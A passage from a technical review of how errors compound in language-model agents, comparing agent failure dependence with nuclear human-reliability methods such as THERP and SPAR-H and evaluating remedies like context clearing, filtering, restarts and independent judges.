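But an unusual call is not necessarily an error. A tool that a third of successful runs used would be off the list, though it evidently works. An agent can also make an error with a listed tool. The invoice agent, for example, can misread 1,540 with the same file reader that every successful run uses. Barke and colleagues' annotators instead marked a failure wherever the agent made no progress toward a correct outcome. Lee's method needs no such judgments, so it could cover about 7,000 runs, but it measures how conventional an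 agent's choice of tools is rather than how often the agent is wrong.

Unusual calls can also follow each other for harmless reasons. An agent that opens a long document with an uncommon reading tool may need five calls to read it all, and Lee's method would count four cases of one unusual call leading to another. The pattern was nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7), so most of it has little to do with failure.

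### Did the unusual calls cause the failures?

Lee's paper calls departure from the usual tools a "causal mechanism" of failure. Its argument is that runs of the same model on the same task differ only through the random choice of tokens, so comparing them resembles a randomised experiment. But that randomness can affect every part of a run, so it doesn't vary the choice of tools while holding the rest of the run fixed. If a chance misreading of the task leads an agent both to pick unusual tools and to fail, unusual tool use will predict failure without causing it. The causation can also run the other way, when an agent that is already stuck starts trying whatever tools it has left.

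To measure the link between consecutive calls, Lee compared each run with its own average. This removes differences that last the whole run, such as a general misunderstanding, but not the effects of temporary problems. If a service stops responding for ten calls, the agent may need unusual tools throughout, and each unusual call will seem to cause the next.

One of Lee's examples shows how hard these explanations are to tell apart. GLM-4.6 had to fetch data and write it to a file. In the successful run, it finished in six steps. In a failed run, it made the same first five calls, then switched to a tool that fetches web pages as HTML, made another 32 unusual calls and never wrote the file. The switch may have caused the unusual calls that followed, or it may have been a response to something that had already gone wrong.

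Lee acknowledges that an unobserved difference between runs could explain both the choice of tools and the outcome. To test this, Lee proposes copying each run at the three-quarter mark, steering one copy back to the usual tools and leaving the other alone. Until someone runs that experiment, the 22.7 points are good evidence that unusual calls cluster within runs, but only weak evidence that earlier ones cause later ones.

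### Early mistakes and late separation

Successful and failed runs looked much the same through the first half. The gap in tool overlap between them was -0.002 after 10 percent of the run, 0.011 after 25 percent, 0.012 after half, 0.015 after three quarters and 0.039 at the end. Only the last two gaps differed significantly from zero. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually and that no single early mistake decides the outcome.

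This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who placed the median decisive error at step 7 of failed coding runs. Both findings could be true, because an agent can make a fatal mistake without changing which tools it uses. GPT-5, for example, built a website in the wrong directory with the same kinds of command it would have used in the right one. Agents are more likely to switch tools after something has visibly gone wrong, and in the coding runs that usually happened well after the decisive error. Most successful coding runs also contained errors, so successful and failed runs may look alike until the failed runs don't recover.

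The late separation is also partly a result of how Lee measured it. Ten percent of a 20-call run is only two calls. A tool used for the last part of the job, such as one that saves the finished file, can reveal a difference between the groups only near the end, and more than half of the final gap appeared in the last quarter. The lack of a significant difference at the halfway point is not firm evidence that the groups had yet to separate, since the 95 percent interval there runs from -0.002 to 0.026 and includes the 0.015 difference that was significant later. In the GLM-4.6 example, the failed run departed from the successful one as early as the sixth of about 38 calls.

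The checkpoints also depend on the final length of each run. The halfway checkpoint falls at call 3 in a six-call success and at call 19 in a 38-call failure, so the analysis compares agents at different stages of the work. Repeating the analysis at fixed call numbers would avoid this.

### Predicting which run of a task will fail

If early trouble leads to later failure, the opening of a run should help predict which attempts at a task will fail. Many published programs predict agent failures well, with AUROC scores between 0.85 and 0.94, so they usually give a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspected that these programs were mostly detecting hard tasks.

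They illustrate the problem with two tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other only once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the easier task a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder one 0.9. Of the 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, for a score of 0.90. Among attempts at the same task, it scores only 0.50, because they all get the same number.

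The same thing happened on a large scale in several collections of repeated runs, including 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. In these collections, more than 99.9 percent of the pairs behind an overall score compared different tasks or different models. The table gives the scores for the Llama runs.

| What the predictor uses | Score over all runs | Score within the same model and task |
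|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of other attempts at the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Runs that end early are missing from the later rows, which could distort the trend. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on only the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, and the score within a task still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

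A stronger model's runs were harder to predict. Over 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score within a task stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two to twenty turns. In a third collection, with 17 models, the score reached 0.83 for the weakest model but was slightly below chance for the two strongest. Programs that other groups had developed did little better early on. Reading the models' internal activations also did little better, with an average score of 0.51. The length of the record so far predicted fairly well over all runs but scored only 0.50 within a task.

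These scores don't measure a, because an early error might matter a great deal without the predictors detecting it. The results do show that task difficulty can account for most of the apparent link between a bad start and a failed run. Estimates of a that pool many different tasks are therefore suspect, especially if the researchers have not compared attempts at the same task.

### Does the failure rate change as a task goes on?

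Another approach uses success rates on whole tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has assembled about 230 software tasks that take people between a second and more than 20 hours. It has many models attempt them, usually several times each, and reports each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a very simple rule could explain METR's early results. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so if h is its time horizon, it completes a task of t minutes with probability

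0.5^(t/h)

This is p^n with minutes in place of steps, and h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. The rule also predicts that an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 minutes for 80 percent success and 59 minutes for 50 percent, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

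In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data. A Weibull curve gives the chance of success as

exp(-(t/s)^w)

where s sets the scale and w the shape. The failure rate is constant if w = 1, falls during the task if w is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for people. With w = 0.6, the failure rate drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. Ord accepted the new analysis within two weeks. "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate", wrote Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where "hazard rate" means the failure rate at a given point in the task.

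The choice of curve matters most when an agent must be highly reliable. If an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time, a constant failure rate implies that it would complete tasks of about nine minutes 99 percent of the time. With w = 0.6, it would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about half a minute. The data don't show which curve is right, because the curves differ most where there are fewest failures to count. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's usual S-shaped curve for seven others. METR (2026) compared more than ten ways of fitting the data and found that several predicted results on new tasks about equally well.

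### How mixed difficulty imitates a falling failure rate

The chance of a first error can fall from step to step even when the agent isn't becoming steadier. In the invoice example, a run still free of errors has an 11 percent chance of going wrong at the first step, 4.5 percent at the tenth and 2.4 percent at the twentieth. The agent has not improved, but most runs on faint batches have gone wrong by the twentieth step, so nearly all the remaining error-free runs are on clear batches. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

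*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the warning correct. (This is not the Zhao who led the study of coding runs.) Tasks that each have a constant failure rate can produce METR's usual curve exactly if the rate differs between tasks and the curve is not steep. In a simulation where every task had a constant rate, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's range for the strongest models. Tasks whose failure rates rise can produce the same curve, so no amount of data with a single run per task could rule out rising rates.

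METR's tasks seem to vary widely in difficulty for a given model, even when they are the same length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at each model's repeated attempts at each task. If length alone determined the chance of success, about 60 percent of these sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83 percent. They also found that difficulty barely increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Over that range, the failure rate per minute would appear to fall simply because longer tasks were hardly any harder.

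Timing errors add to the problem by putting tasks at the wrong lengths, which flattens the curve and again looks like a falling failure rate. METR estimates that a single person's time on a task is within a factor of about three of the true value in 80 percent of cases. A few odd failures on easy tasks can also flatten the curve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the fitted curve became much steeper and the model's 80 percent horizon nearly doubled.

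Applying these curves to dependence between steps also poses a more basic difficulty. A time horizon measures the human labour in a task. It is not how long an AI can work independently, as METR (2026) points out in a separate note on its method. An agent might need ten steps for one two-hour task and 200 for another, so a rate per human minute cannot be converted into k or c.

### Using repeated runs to find the direction

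Zhao shows that repeated runs can separate mixed difficulty from a changing failure rate. Suppose the invoice agent completes 46 percent of batches of ten without an error, averaged over clear and faint scans. When it processes each batch twice, both runs are error-free in 34 percent of cases. If the error rate stays constant during a run, the agent would also complete 34 percent of batches of twenty without an error, because two runs of ten steps carry the same risk as one run of twenty. The two percentages match however much the batches differ in difficulty, provided that the short and long batches have the same mix of scans.

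If the failure rate rises during a task, two short runs are safer than one run twice as long. A single run with the same total risk as the two short runs is therefore less than twice as long as each of them. If the failure rate falls, it is more than twice as long.

No model's results in METR's data clearly pointed to a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the first of two data releases, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, Zhao estimated the match at 1.2 to 1.35 times the original length, and the 95 percent intervals all excluded 2. These estimates use only pairs of runs that started at different times, so a temporary fault that affected several runs at once is unlikely to explain them. The second release gave weaker support for a rising rate. Three of the five strong models with enough data showed one, but none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

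Even the stronger result doesn't establish that errors lead to more errors. Zhao's calculation assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. If a four-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a two-hour task, perhaps because it requires a better plan from the start, the data could look the same even if earlier errors didn't cause later ones.

Several effects change the shape of the curve, in different directions. Self-conditioning should make the failure rate rise during a run. It can't affect the first error, but many runs survive that error, so the share of surviving runs with errors in their records grows over time. Recovery tends to lower the rate. An agent that can repair most mistakes, given time, fails mainly because of those it makes near the end, so a task ten times as long is much less than ten times as risky. A mix of easy and hard tasks also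 makes the rate appear to fall.

A flat curve therefore doesn't prove independence, since these effects can cancel out. In the invoice example, if the error rate of every batch rose by 9 percent between the first step and the second (from 0.02 to 0.0218 and from 0.20 to 0.218), the overall rate among runs still free of errors would stay at 0.11. Zhao recommends giving agents the same task at several lengths, running each version repeatedly and planting errors in some of the runs. Each of METR's tasks comes in only one length, so its data can't be used for that comparison.

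## Comparing the agent with a human operator and calculating the risk of a run

An experiment that plants errors in an agent's record produces two failure rates for the same work, one with a clean record and one after a failure. These are the k and c that nuclear risk analysts use in THERP, their method for estimating human error, so agents and operators can share one scale. The degree of dependence, a, is easiest to interpret in terms of success. An agent succeeds with probability 1 - k when no earlier failure influences it and with probability 1 - c after a failure, and

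1 - (1 - c)/(1 - k) = (c - k)/(1 - k) = a

so a is the share of its success rate that the agent loses after an error. If it normally gets 80 percent of invoices right but only 40 percent after a mistake, a is 0.5, which THERP calls high dependence.

Some researchers already report this quantity under another name. Nam and colleagues reported the share of accuracy that models lost when their record held two wrong replies. GPT-4.1 lost 64 percent, which is above the level for high dependence, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 6 percent, which is close to the level for low dependence. Tsui's blind spot is also a value of *a*, although it concerns correcting an error rather than making a new one. It averaged 0.645 in models without reasoning training.

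### Agents on the operator's scale

The contextual-drag results can be converted in the same way. In the table, k is the failure rate on AIME 2024 problems from a clean start, and c is the failure rate with one wrong draft in the context. Both are calculated from the success rates that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Model | k | c | a | Position on THERP's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.481 | 0.825 | 0.66 | Between high and complete |
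| Qwen3-32B | 0.350 | 0.588 | 0.37 | Between moderate and high |
| Nemotron-32B | 0.163 | 0.325 | 0.19 | Slightly above moderate |
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.01 | Close to zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.00 | Zero |

No single level of dependence would suit all these models, and one level may not suit even a single model across tasks and prompts. For Qwen3-32B, a is 0.09 on problems from the 2024 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament and 0.45 on the Game of 24. GPT-OSS-20B is more consistent across tasks, with values between 0.61 and 0.67 on six of the eight, but its value depends heavily on the prompt. Over the four maths contests, a was about 0.65 when the prompt included an instruction to check the draft and about 0.2 when it included the draft without that instruction. A THERP analyst assigns a level to a pair of human actions, but an agent's level has to be assigned for a particular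 model, task and prompt.

The value of a can also be low when failures rise sharply. On the 2025 tournament problems, one wrong draft raised GPT-5's failure rate from 8.9 to 15.2 percent, a relative increase of 70 percent, but a was only 0.07 because the model still solved most of the problems.

The conversion treats a wrong draft as the agent's own earlier failure on the same problem, so the values apply more to retries than to the next invoice. For work on a different item, the best estimate is still about 0.18, from He and colleagues' unrelated problems. Ten AIME problems is also a small sample. Sampling error could move a by up to about 0.12 in either direction for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.08 for GPT-5, and another ten problems might give quite different values. But each model tried the same problems with and without a draft, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap between k and c.

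Estimates that lack this control can be much too high. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models an agent whose chance of success is lower on every attempt made with a failure in its context than on its first attempt. Yang fits the model to published results for a coding agent from Verdent, which fixed 76.1 percent of a set of software bugs at the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. It would have fixed 98.6 percent within three if every attempt at every bug had the same 76.1 percent chance of success. The fit gives each retry an 11.3 percent chance, which makes *a* equal to 0.85.

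However, the bugs left after a first attempt are harder than average. Yang acknowledges this problem for two other coding agents, which started every attempt from scratch. One of them, USEagent, fixed 33.2 percent of its bugs at the first attempt and 49.5 percent within five. With those figures, Yang's formula gives an a of about 0.80, even though no earlier attempt was in the context. For the other agent, OpenHands, a is 0.76. The difficulty of the remaining bugs could therefore account for most of the 0.85. The model's close fit to the Verdent results isn't evidence against this, because Yang adjusted one free value to match one number.

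### How well researchers have measured human dependence

Swain and Guttmann chose THERP's values by judgment, so the human side of the comparison also needs data. Yang and Park estimate *a* from an experiment in which students ran a simplified nuclear plant simulator, following a written procedure to raise the reactor's power from 2 to 50 percent. Professional operators had also used the simulator, but they made too few errors to analyse.

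For each pair of actions, let w be the number of students who failed the first action and m the number who failed both. The ratio m/w is an estimate of c, which gives

a = (m/w - k)/(1 - k)

Yang and Park list results for eight pairs. The values of *a* range from 0.20 to 1.00, with a median just above 0.5. That is close to THERP's figure for high dependence, but each estimate depends on only one or two students who failed both actions. In one pair, only one of 16 students failed the first action, and that student also failed the second. The formula treats this as complete dependence, although one such case is compatible with a conditional failure rate as low as 2.5 percent. For another pair, the listed failure rate of 0.25 among 15 students would mean 3.75 students, so the two parts of that calculation seem to come from slightly different groups.

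The study covers 11 actions, which form 55 pairs, but all eight pairs listed include at least one joint failure. The value of *a* would be zero for any pair where some students failed the first action but none failed both. The listed range therefore probably overstates how dependent a typical pair is.

The basic error rate, k, is another weak point. Yang and Park could not measure it because they assume that earlier actions influenced every action in the experiment. They instead used 0.001, a value from SPAR-H, a later method that borrows THERP's levels. But students failed the first action of these pairs between 6 and 33 percent of the time, which suggests that 0.001 is far too low for them. In the pair with the lowest a, one in five of the students who failed the first action also failed the second. If students would fail that second action 10 percent of the time regardless of the first,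 a drops from 0.20 to 0.11, and if they would fail it 20 percent of the time, a is zero.

The counts also don't distinguish between one failure causing another and both having the same cause. A poorly prepared student may fail both actions without the first failure affecting the second, just as faint scans can make an agent misread several invoices. Dependence is easier to measure in agents than in people because researchers can have an agent repeat a task from an identical starting point, while a student who repeats the procedure has already learned from the first try.

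Yang and Park also tested which features of a pair of actions were associated with dependence. Estimated dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the screen and 40 points lower when they were different types of task. It was 28 points higher when they required different kinds of thinking, perhaps because a diagnosis and the action that follows it are parts of one task. Being on the same page of the procedure made no significant difference. They describe these results as preliminary.

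Other researchers want to replace the fixed levels altogether. Paglioni and Groth (2024), in *Dependency Idioms for Quantitative Human Reliability Analysis*, argue that the treatment of dependence still lacks an account of causes and propose building one from causal networks. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, also use a network of probabilities and include a case study of operators recovering from a loss of power at a plant. For now, saying that an agent shows "high dependence" compares it more with a convention among risk analysts than with measured human behaviour.

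### Whether dependence has the same causes

Even if an agent and an operator had the same a, a remedy that worked for one might fail for the other if the causes differed. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012, Idaho National Laboratory) explains human dependence as a persistent mindset. An operator misunderstands the situation, interprets new information to fit the misunderstanding and keeps acting on it. Dependence ends when the operator receives information that changes this understanding. Whaley and Kelly ask analysts to consider whether the same person or crew performs both actions, how much time passes between them, whether the location changes and whether new cues appear. Analysts normally account for stress separately, by adjusting the error rate of every action it affects.

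| Factor | Human operator | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same actor | One person carries a mindset from action to action | One model takes every step, and often checks the work too |
| Closeness in time | Memory fades, and a break can bring a fresh view | An old entry stays readable until the software removes it |
| Shared cues | One misleading instrument can cause two errors | One blurred scan or wrong note can cause two errors |
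| Wrong belief | Persists in the operator's mind | Persists in the record, the plan or a file |
| Stress and fatigue | Affect many actions and wear off slowly | No stress, but accuracy can fall as the context grows |

The agent most resembles a human operator in how shared cues and wrong beliefs affect it. When GPT-5 built a website in the wrong directory, it had a wrong belief about its situation, and no error message contradicted that belief until step 23. Whaley and Kelly list a lack of feedback as one reason to expect dependence between errors.

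Strong feedback may not correct an agent as reliably as Whaley and Kelly expect it to correct an operator. Their example is a leak at a pressurised-water reactor during a shutdown. A relief valve stuck open and about 2,000 gallons of coolant drained away, though the operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then assessed how close the plant had come to core damage. In the most important scenario, the operators fail to diagnose the leak and then fail to inject water during the 70 minutes they have left. Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence between these failures because by then the pumps would be malfunctioning and alarms sounding, which would force the operators to think again.

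*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that agents that fail have often ignored contrary evidence, so an analyst shouldn't set dependence to zero just because the agent will receive an error message.

The effect of closeness in time hardly carries over from human operators to agents. A day's pause doesn't change an agent's context, and in the conversations Li and colleagues studied, old replies did about as much harm as recent ones.

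When one operator takes over from another, both the person and the memory of earlier events change. In an agent, developers can change the model and the record separately, by giving the old record to a new model or an empty record to the old model. They can also change who appears to have written the record, and that change alone removed Gemma's bias toward its first answer.

The analogy with a human operator fails for slips. Whaley and Kelly distinguish a slip, made by someone who understands the situation, from a mistake, which comes from misunderstanding it, and they treat a later error as more likely only after a mistake. The invoice agent's 1,450 is a slip, but the agent writes it down and later reads it as a fact. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test, wrong totals in the record also made further errors more frequent in models that answered without thinking, even though the instructions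 remained correct and in view. For such agents, it would be wrong to assume zero dependence after a slip.

Boring suggests that simulations of operators should attribute dependence between errors entirely to shared influences such as stress, which builds up after a delay and lingers once its cause has gone. The nearest equivalent in an agent is a long context, but software can shorten that between steps, so its effect need not linger. Shared influences also can't explain why planted errors led to further errors in Sinha and colleagues' test, which kept the task and the length fixed. Researchers can't run the same test on a human operator because they can't rewrite a person's memory.

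An agent's developer can change what the next step will read, because software can erase the agent's record, correct one figure in it or copy it into hundreds of new runs. An analyst can do little to change a human operator's memory and has to plan for it as it is.

The size of the unit also affects whether analysts should assume dependence. THERP applies its dependence levels to small subtasks, such as pressing a button, and requires analysts to justify any assumption of independence. SPAR-H applies the same levels to whole failure events, each made up of many tasks, which Boring points out departs from the original intent. Whaley and Kelly therefore require analysts to justify dependence instead for these larger units. An agent's single command is much like a button press, so THERP's default of assuming dependence is safer within a run. Independence is a better starting point for separate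 tasks in fresh sessions, unless the agent carries files or memories from one to the next.

Agents can also benefit from having dealt with an earlier error, a possibility that THERP's equations leave out. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 613 pairs of errors and finds that agents that had recovered from one error were better at recovering from a later error of the same type, with little evidence of a benefit for other types. The agents may have reused a method from the earlier repair, but the runs with a successful repair may also have been easier. This finding is about repairing errors, so an earlier error could still make new ones more likely.

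No published study appears to have used THERP or SPAR-H to assign error probabilities and levels of dependence to a language-model agent. The nearest application is to self-driving cars, for which Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, look for machine equivalents of the factors that affect human performance. They match attention with how the car's computer allocates its resources, and fatigue with worn or badly calibrated sensors, but they do not estimate probabilities. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on accident investigation to trace an incident through a chain of causes, including the agent's training and design. Other work applies language models to human reliability analysis. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) uses language-model agents to simulate human crews, and Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution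 for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, considers how language models could assist the analysts.

### When failure takes an error and a missed check

If any error ruins a run, the chance of failure is the same whether or not earlier errors make later ones more likely. With an error rate of 0.01 per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or 36.6 percent, so 63.4 percent of runs fail.

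Dependence matters when a run fails only if the agent makes an error and a check then misses it. Let q be the share of errors that the check would miss if the agent's error had no influence on it. With dependence a between the error and the check, the share missed is a + (1 - a)q, and a run of n steps fails with probability

1 - (1 - k[a + (1 - a)q])^n

The table gives the results for 100 steps, an error rate of 0.01 and a check that would miss one independent error in ten.

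| Dependence between error and check | Errors missed | Runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 9.5% |
| Low | 14.5% | 13.5% |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 20.5% |
| High | 55% | 42.4% |
| Complete | 100% | 63.4% |

Under complete dependence, the failure rate is the same as with no check. Under high dependence, improving the check hardly helps. Even if it caught every independent error, so that *q* was zero, failures would fall only from 42 to 39 percent of runs. Halving the agent's error rate would reduce them to 24 percent, and halving *a* would reduce them to 28 percent.

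Adding a second check of the same quality cuts failures from 9.5 to 1.0 percent if all the checks are independent. If each check has high dependence on the failure before it, the second cuts failures only from 42 to 26 percent. SPAR-H's rule for a series of people checking the same work assumes at least moderate dependence for the third failure in a row and at least high dependence for the fourth. Whaley and Kelly limit this rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder, where trust between colleagues can weaken the check. Several copies of one model reading the same record are in a similar position, though for different reasons.

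Tsui's results show that testing a check on the wrong kind of error can be very misleading. On school maths, models without reasoning training missed 11.9 percent of errors in the user's message and 81.7 percent of the same errors in their own text. If a check missed errors at the first rate, 11 percent of these 100-step runs would fail, compared with 56 percent at the second. The 11 percent figure may be closer for reasoning models, which had little or no blind spot. If the check's miss rate on the agent's own errors can be measured, that rate should replace the whole bracket in the calculation. The scale of dependence is useful mainly when the only tests available used somebody else's errors.

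The check can also introduce errors, because an agent that makes one error in 100 steps leaves 99 correct steps that the check could make wrong. If the check makes one in 1,000 correct steps wrong, the failure rate rises from 9.5 to 18 percent with an independent check and from 42 to 48 percent under high dependence.

The formula assumes that every run is equally difficult. If half of the runs have an error rate of 0.002 per step and the other half 0.018, the average is still 0.01, but under high dependence 37 percent of runs fail instead of 42 percent, because more of the missed errors occur in runs that would have failed anyway. The number of steps is also uncertain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, which in this example would raise the failure rate under high dependence from 10 to 36 percent.

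Small differences in the risk of one run become large over many runs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing the next n tasks without a failure. If every task starts from scratch and fails at the rates in the table, the agent has a 37 percent chance of completing ten in a row with an independent check and a 0.4 percent chance with a highly dependent check.

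### When the agent can repair an error later

An agent that misses an error in the check right after a step can still recover later. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) models a context that is either clean or "poisoned" by one of two kinds of error. The software reports a syntactic error, such as a malformed command, but a semantic error, such as a valid command with the wrong amount, runs without an error message. Each kind has its own probability of recovery at every step.

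Suppose the agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps, and half of these errors are silent while the other half are reported. At each later step, it has a 50 percent chance of clearing a reported error but only a 2 percent chance of clearing a silent one. A reported error lasts two steps on average and a silent one lasts 50. At step 100, a silent error is present in about 18 percent of runs and a reported one in less than 1 percent. If the result depends only on the final state, about 19 percent of 100-step runs fail, compared with 63 percent if the agent never repairs anything. Doubling the recovery rate for silent errors would reduce the share of runs with a silent error at step 100 from 18 to 11 percent, while doubling it for reported errors would make almost no difference to the failure rate.

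The model again includes a severity parameter, a, which is the share of its normal success rate that the agent loses while its context is poisoned. If a is 0.5 and 19 percent of contexts are poisoned, accuracy at that step is about 10 percent below its normal level. It would be equally low if a were 1 and half as many contexts were poisoned. A curve of accuracy by step therefore can't distinguish severe errors that the agent soon clears from milder ones that last longer, and the paper tests how much this ambiguity affects its estimates. Researchers can measure the recovery rate separately by planting an error and recording how many steps it survives, as Xiao and colleagues did with false statements in memory.

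## Reducing dependence between steps

An early mistake can affect a later step when the agent reuses the wrong result, continues a pattern of errors, sticks to an answer it has already given, or reads the mistake back from storage outside the context. A remedy for one of these may not prevent the others. For example, deleting the invoice agent's old replies removes the pattern of errors and any answer the agent might stick to. But the next step still needs a running total from another source, and that total may be wrong.

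### Clearing, filtering and restarting

The simplest remedy is to keep less of the agent's history in its context. In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues limited Gemma 3 12B to its most recent turns in the running-sum task, and it stayed accurate for longer when fewer turns were kept. They point out that a fixed window suits only tasks without long-range dependencies. The running sum fits because the model needs only the last total from its earlier outputs. A coding agent, however, may well retry a design it rejected twenty steps ago if the reasons are no longer in its context.

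The researchers also tried leaving the record in place and telling the model to recheck its previous total at every turn. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first, but the rechecking used so many tokens that they ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking on barely improved, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

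A compromise is to clean the record before the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning wrong drafts. In one, the model revises the draft. In the other, it writes a general strategy for the problem without seeing the draft, then uses that strategy to pick out the draft's correct and useful steps. In both, the model then solves the problem with the cleaned draft in view. These are some of the results on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions.

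| Model | Clean start | Wrong draft, untouched | Wrong draft, revised | Wrong draft, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 39.4% | 48.2% | 68.5% |

Revising helped much less here, probably because the model has to read the wrong draft to revise it, so the draft can influence it in the same way. Filtering worked nearly as well as a clean start on GPQA, but not on a test of reasoning about code, where filtering raised Qwen3-32B's score from 54.0 to 62.9 percent and a clean start raised it to 75.8 percent.

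Both methods at least double the cost. Filtering beat a clean start in only five of the 18 combinations of model and task in the main comparison. If the agent has detected that its draft is wrong, deleting the draft is therefore usually cheaper and at least as good. Filtering makes more sense when the agent can't determine whether the draft is wrong, or when the record contains results that would be expensive to obtain again.

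Restarting a whole run is the most drastic way to clear a record, and it requires deciding which runs to abandon. Lee proposes a monitor that, when each run is three quarters complete, compares the tools the agent has used with those that most successful runs used, then restarts the third of runs with the least overlap. Lee estimates from recorded runs that this would raise the success rate of the restarted runs by 8.8 percentage points. Nobody has used the monitor on live runs.

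A gain of 8.8 points in one third of runs averages out to about 3 points over all runs. The restarted runs have already used three quarters of their steps, so restarting them would increase total computation by about a quarter. The monitor also requires a set of earlier successes on the same task, and a rough estimate of how long a run will last so that it can step in at the right moment. These conditions are easy to meet for a task that an agent repeats every day, but not for a new task.

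A restart also throws away what the agent has learned, such as the test results that seemed to help gpt-5.4-mini in its retries. It doesn't undo errors outside the context either, and restoring files and accounts as well may not be enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* judges that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have sufficed in only 35 of its 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to state shared by several agents.

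### Checking without the agent's own account

The fresh session that Zhang and colleagues used to diagnose snowballing can also reduce it, because an agent can't justify an earlier answer that it can't see. In 2023 Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed Chain-of-Verification, in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers them separately and then revises. Answering the questions separately helps most when the model can't see the draft.

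The questions still come from the draft, which limits the errors they can reveal. If the invoice agent reopens invoice 2 to answer a question about its amount, it will probably notice the 1,450. But if it missed the eleventh invoice entirely, the draft has no claim about that invoice to question.

Another option is to give the check to a separate judge that reads the evidence for itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists which kinds of control could have observed and reached the error in each failed run. An independent judge could have done so in 74 percent of these runs, rules fixed at the start (the goal, the permitted actions and the conditions for success) in 67 percent, and rechecking beliefs against the environment in 43 percent. These shares overlap because several controls could have reached the same error.

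The ranking changes when the paper picks the most direct control for each run. It picks the judge in only 11 runs and recording the source of every stored fact in 20, mostly runs in which an agent had made something up. A judge could catch many kinds of error partly because its job is so general, since an attentive reader might in principle notice almost anything in the record. These assessments haven't been tested, so the percentages give only the share of errors that a control had a chance to catch, and a real judge will miss some of those.

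In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models find the first mistake in an agent's run. They collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and biological data analysis, and had two people independently mark the first mistake in each. Six language models then tried to find it in a selection of these runs. The best of them picked the exact step in 26.8 percent of failed software runs and 32.3 percent of failed command-line runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake about half the time.

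The judges did better at detecting whether a run had failed at all, but their errors differed. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82 percent of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were sound. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32 percent of the failures. None of the six judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, so current models may do better. A developer would still have to measure how often a judge misses failures and how often it flags sound runs before relying on it.

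Missing the first mistake matters because wrong steps came in clusters. After a correct step, the next was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software engineering and 5.3 percent in command-line work. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4 and 58.1 percent. Using these rates as k and c gives *a* = 0.39 and 0.56, on either side of the value for high dependence in a human operator. Both probably overestimate how much one error causes another, because the calculation pools easy and hard tasks.

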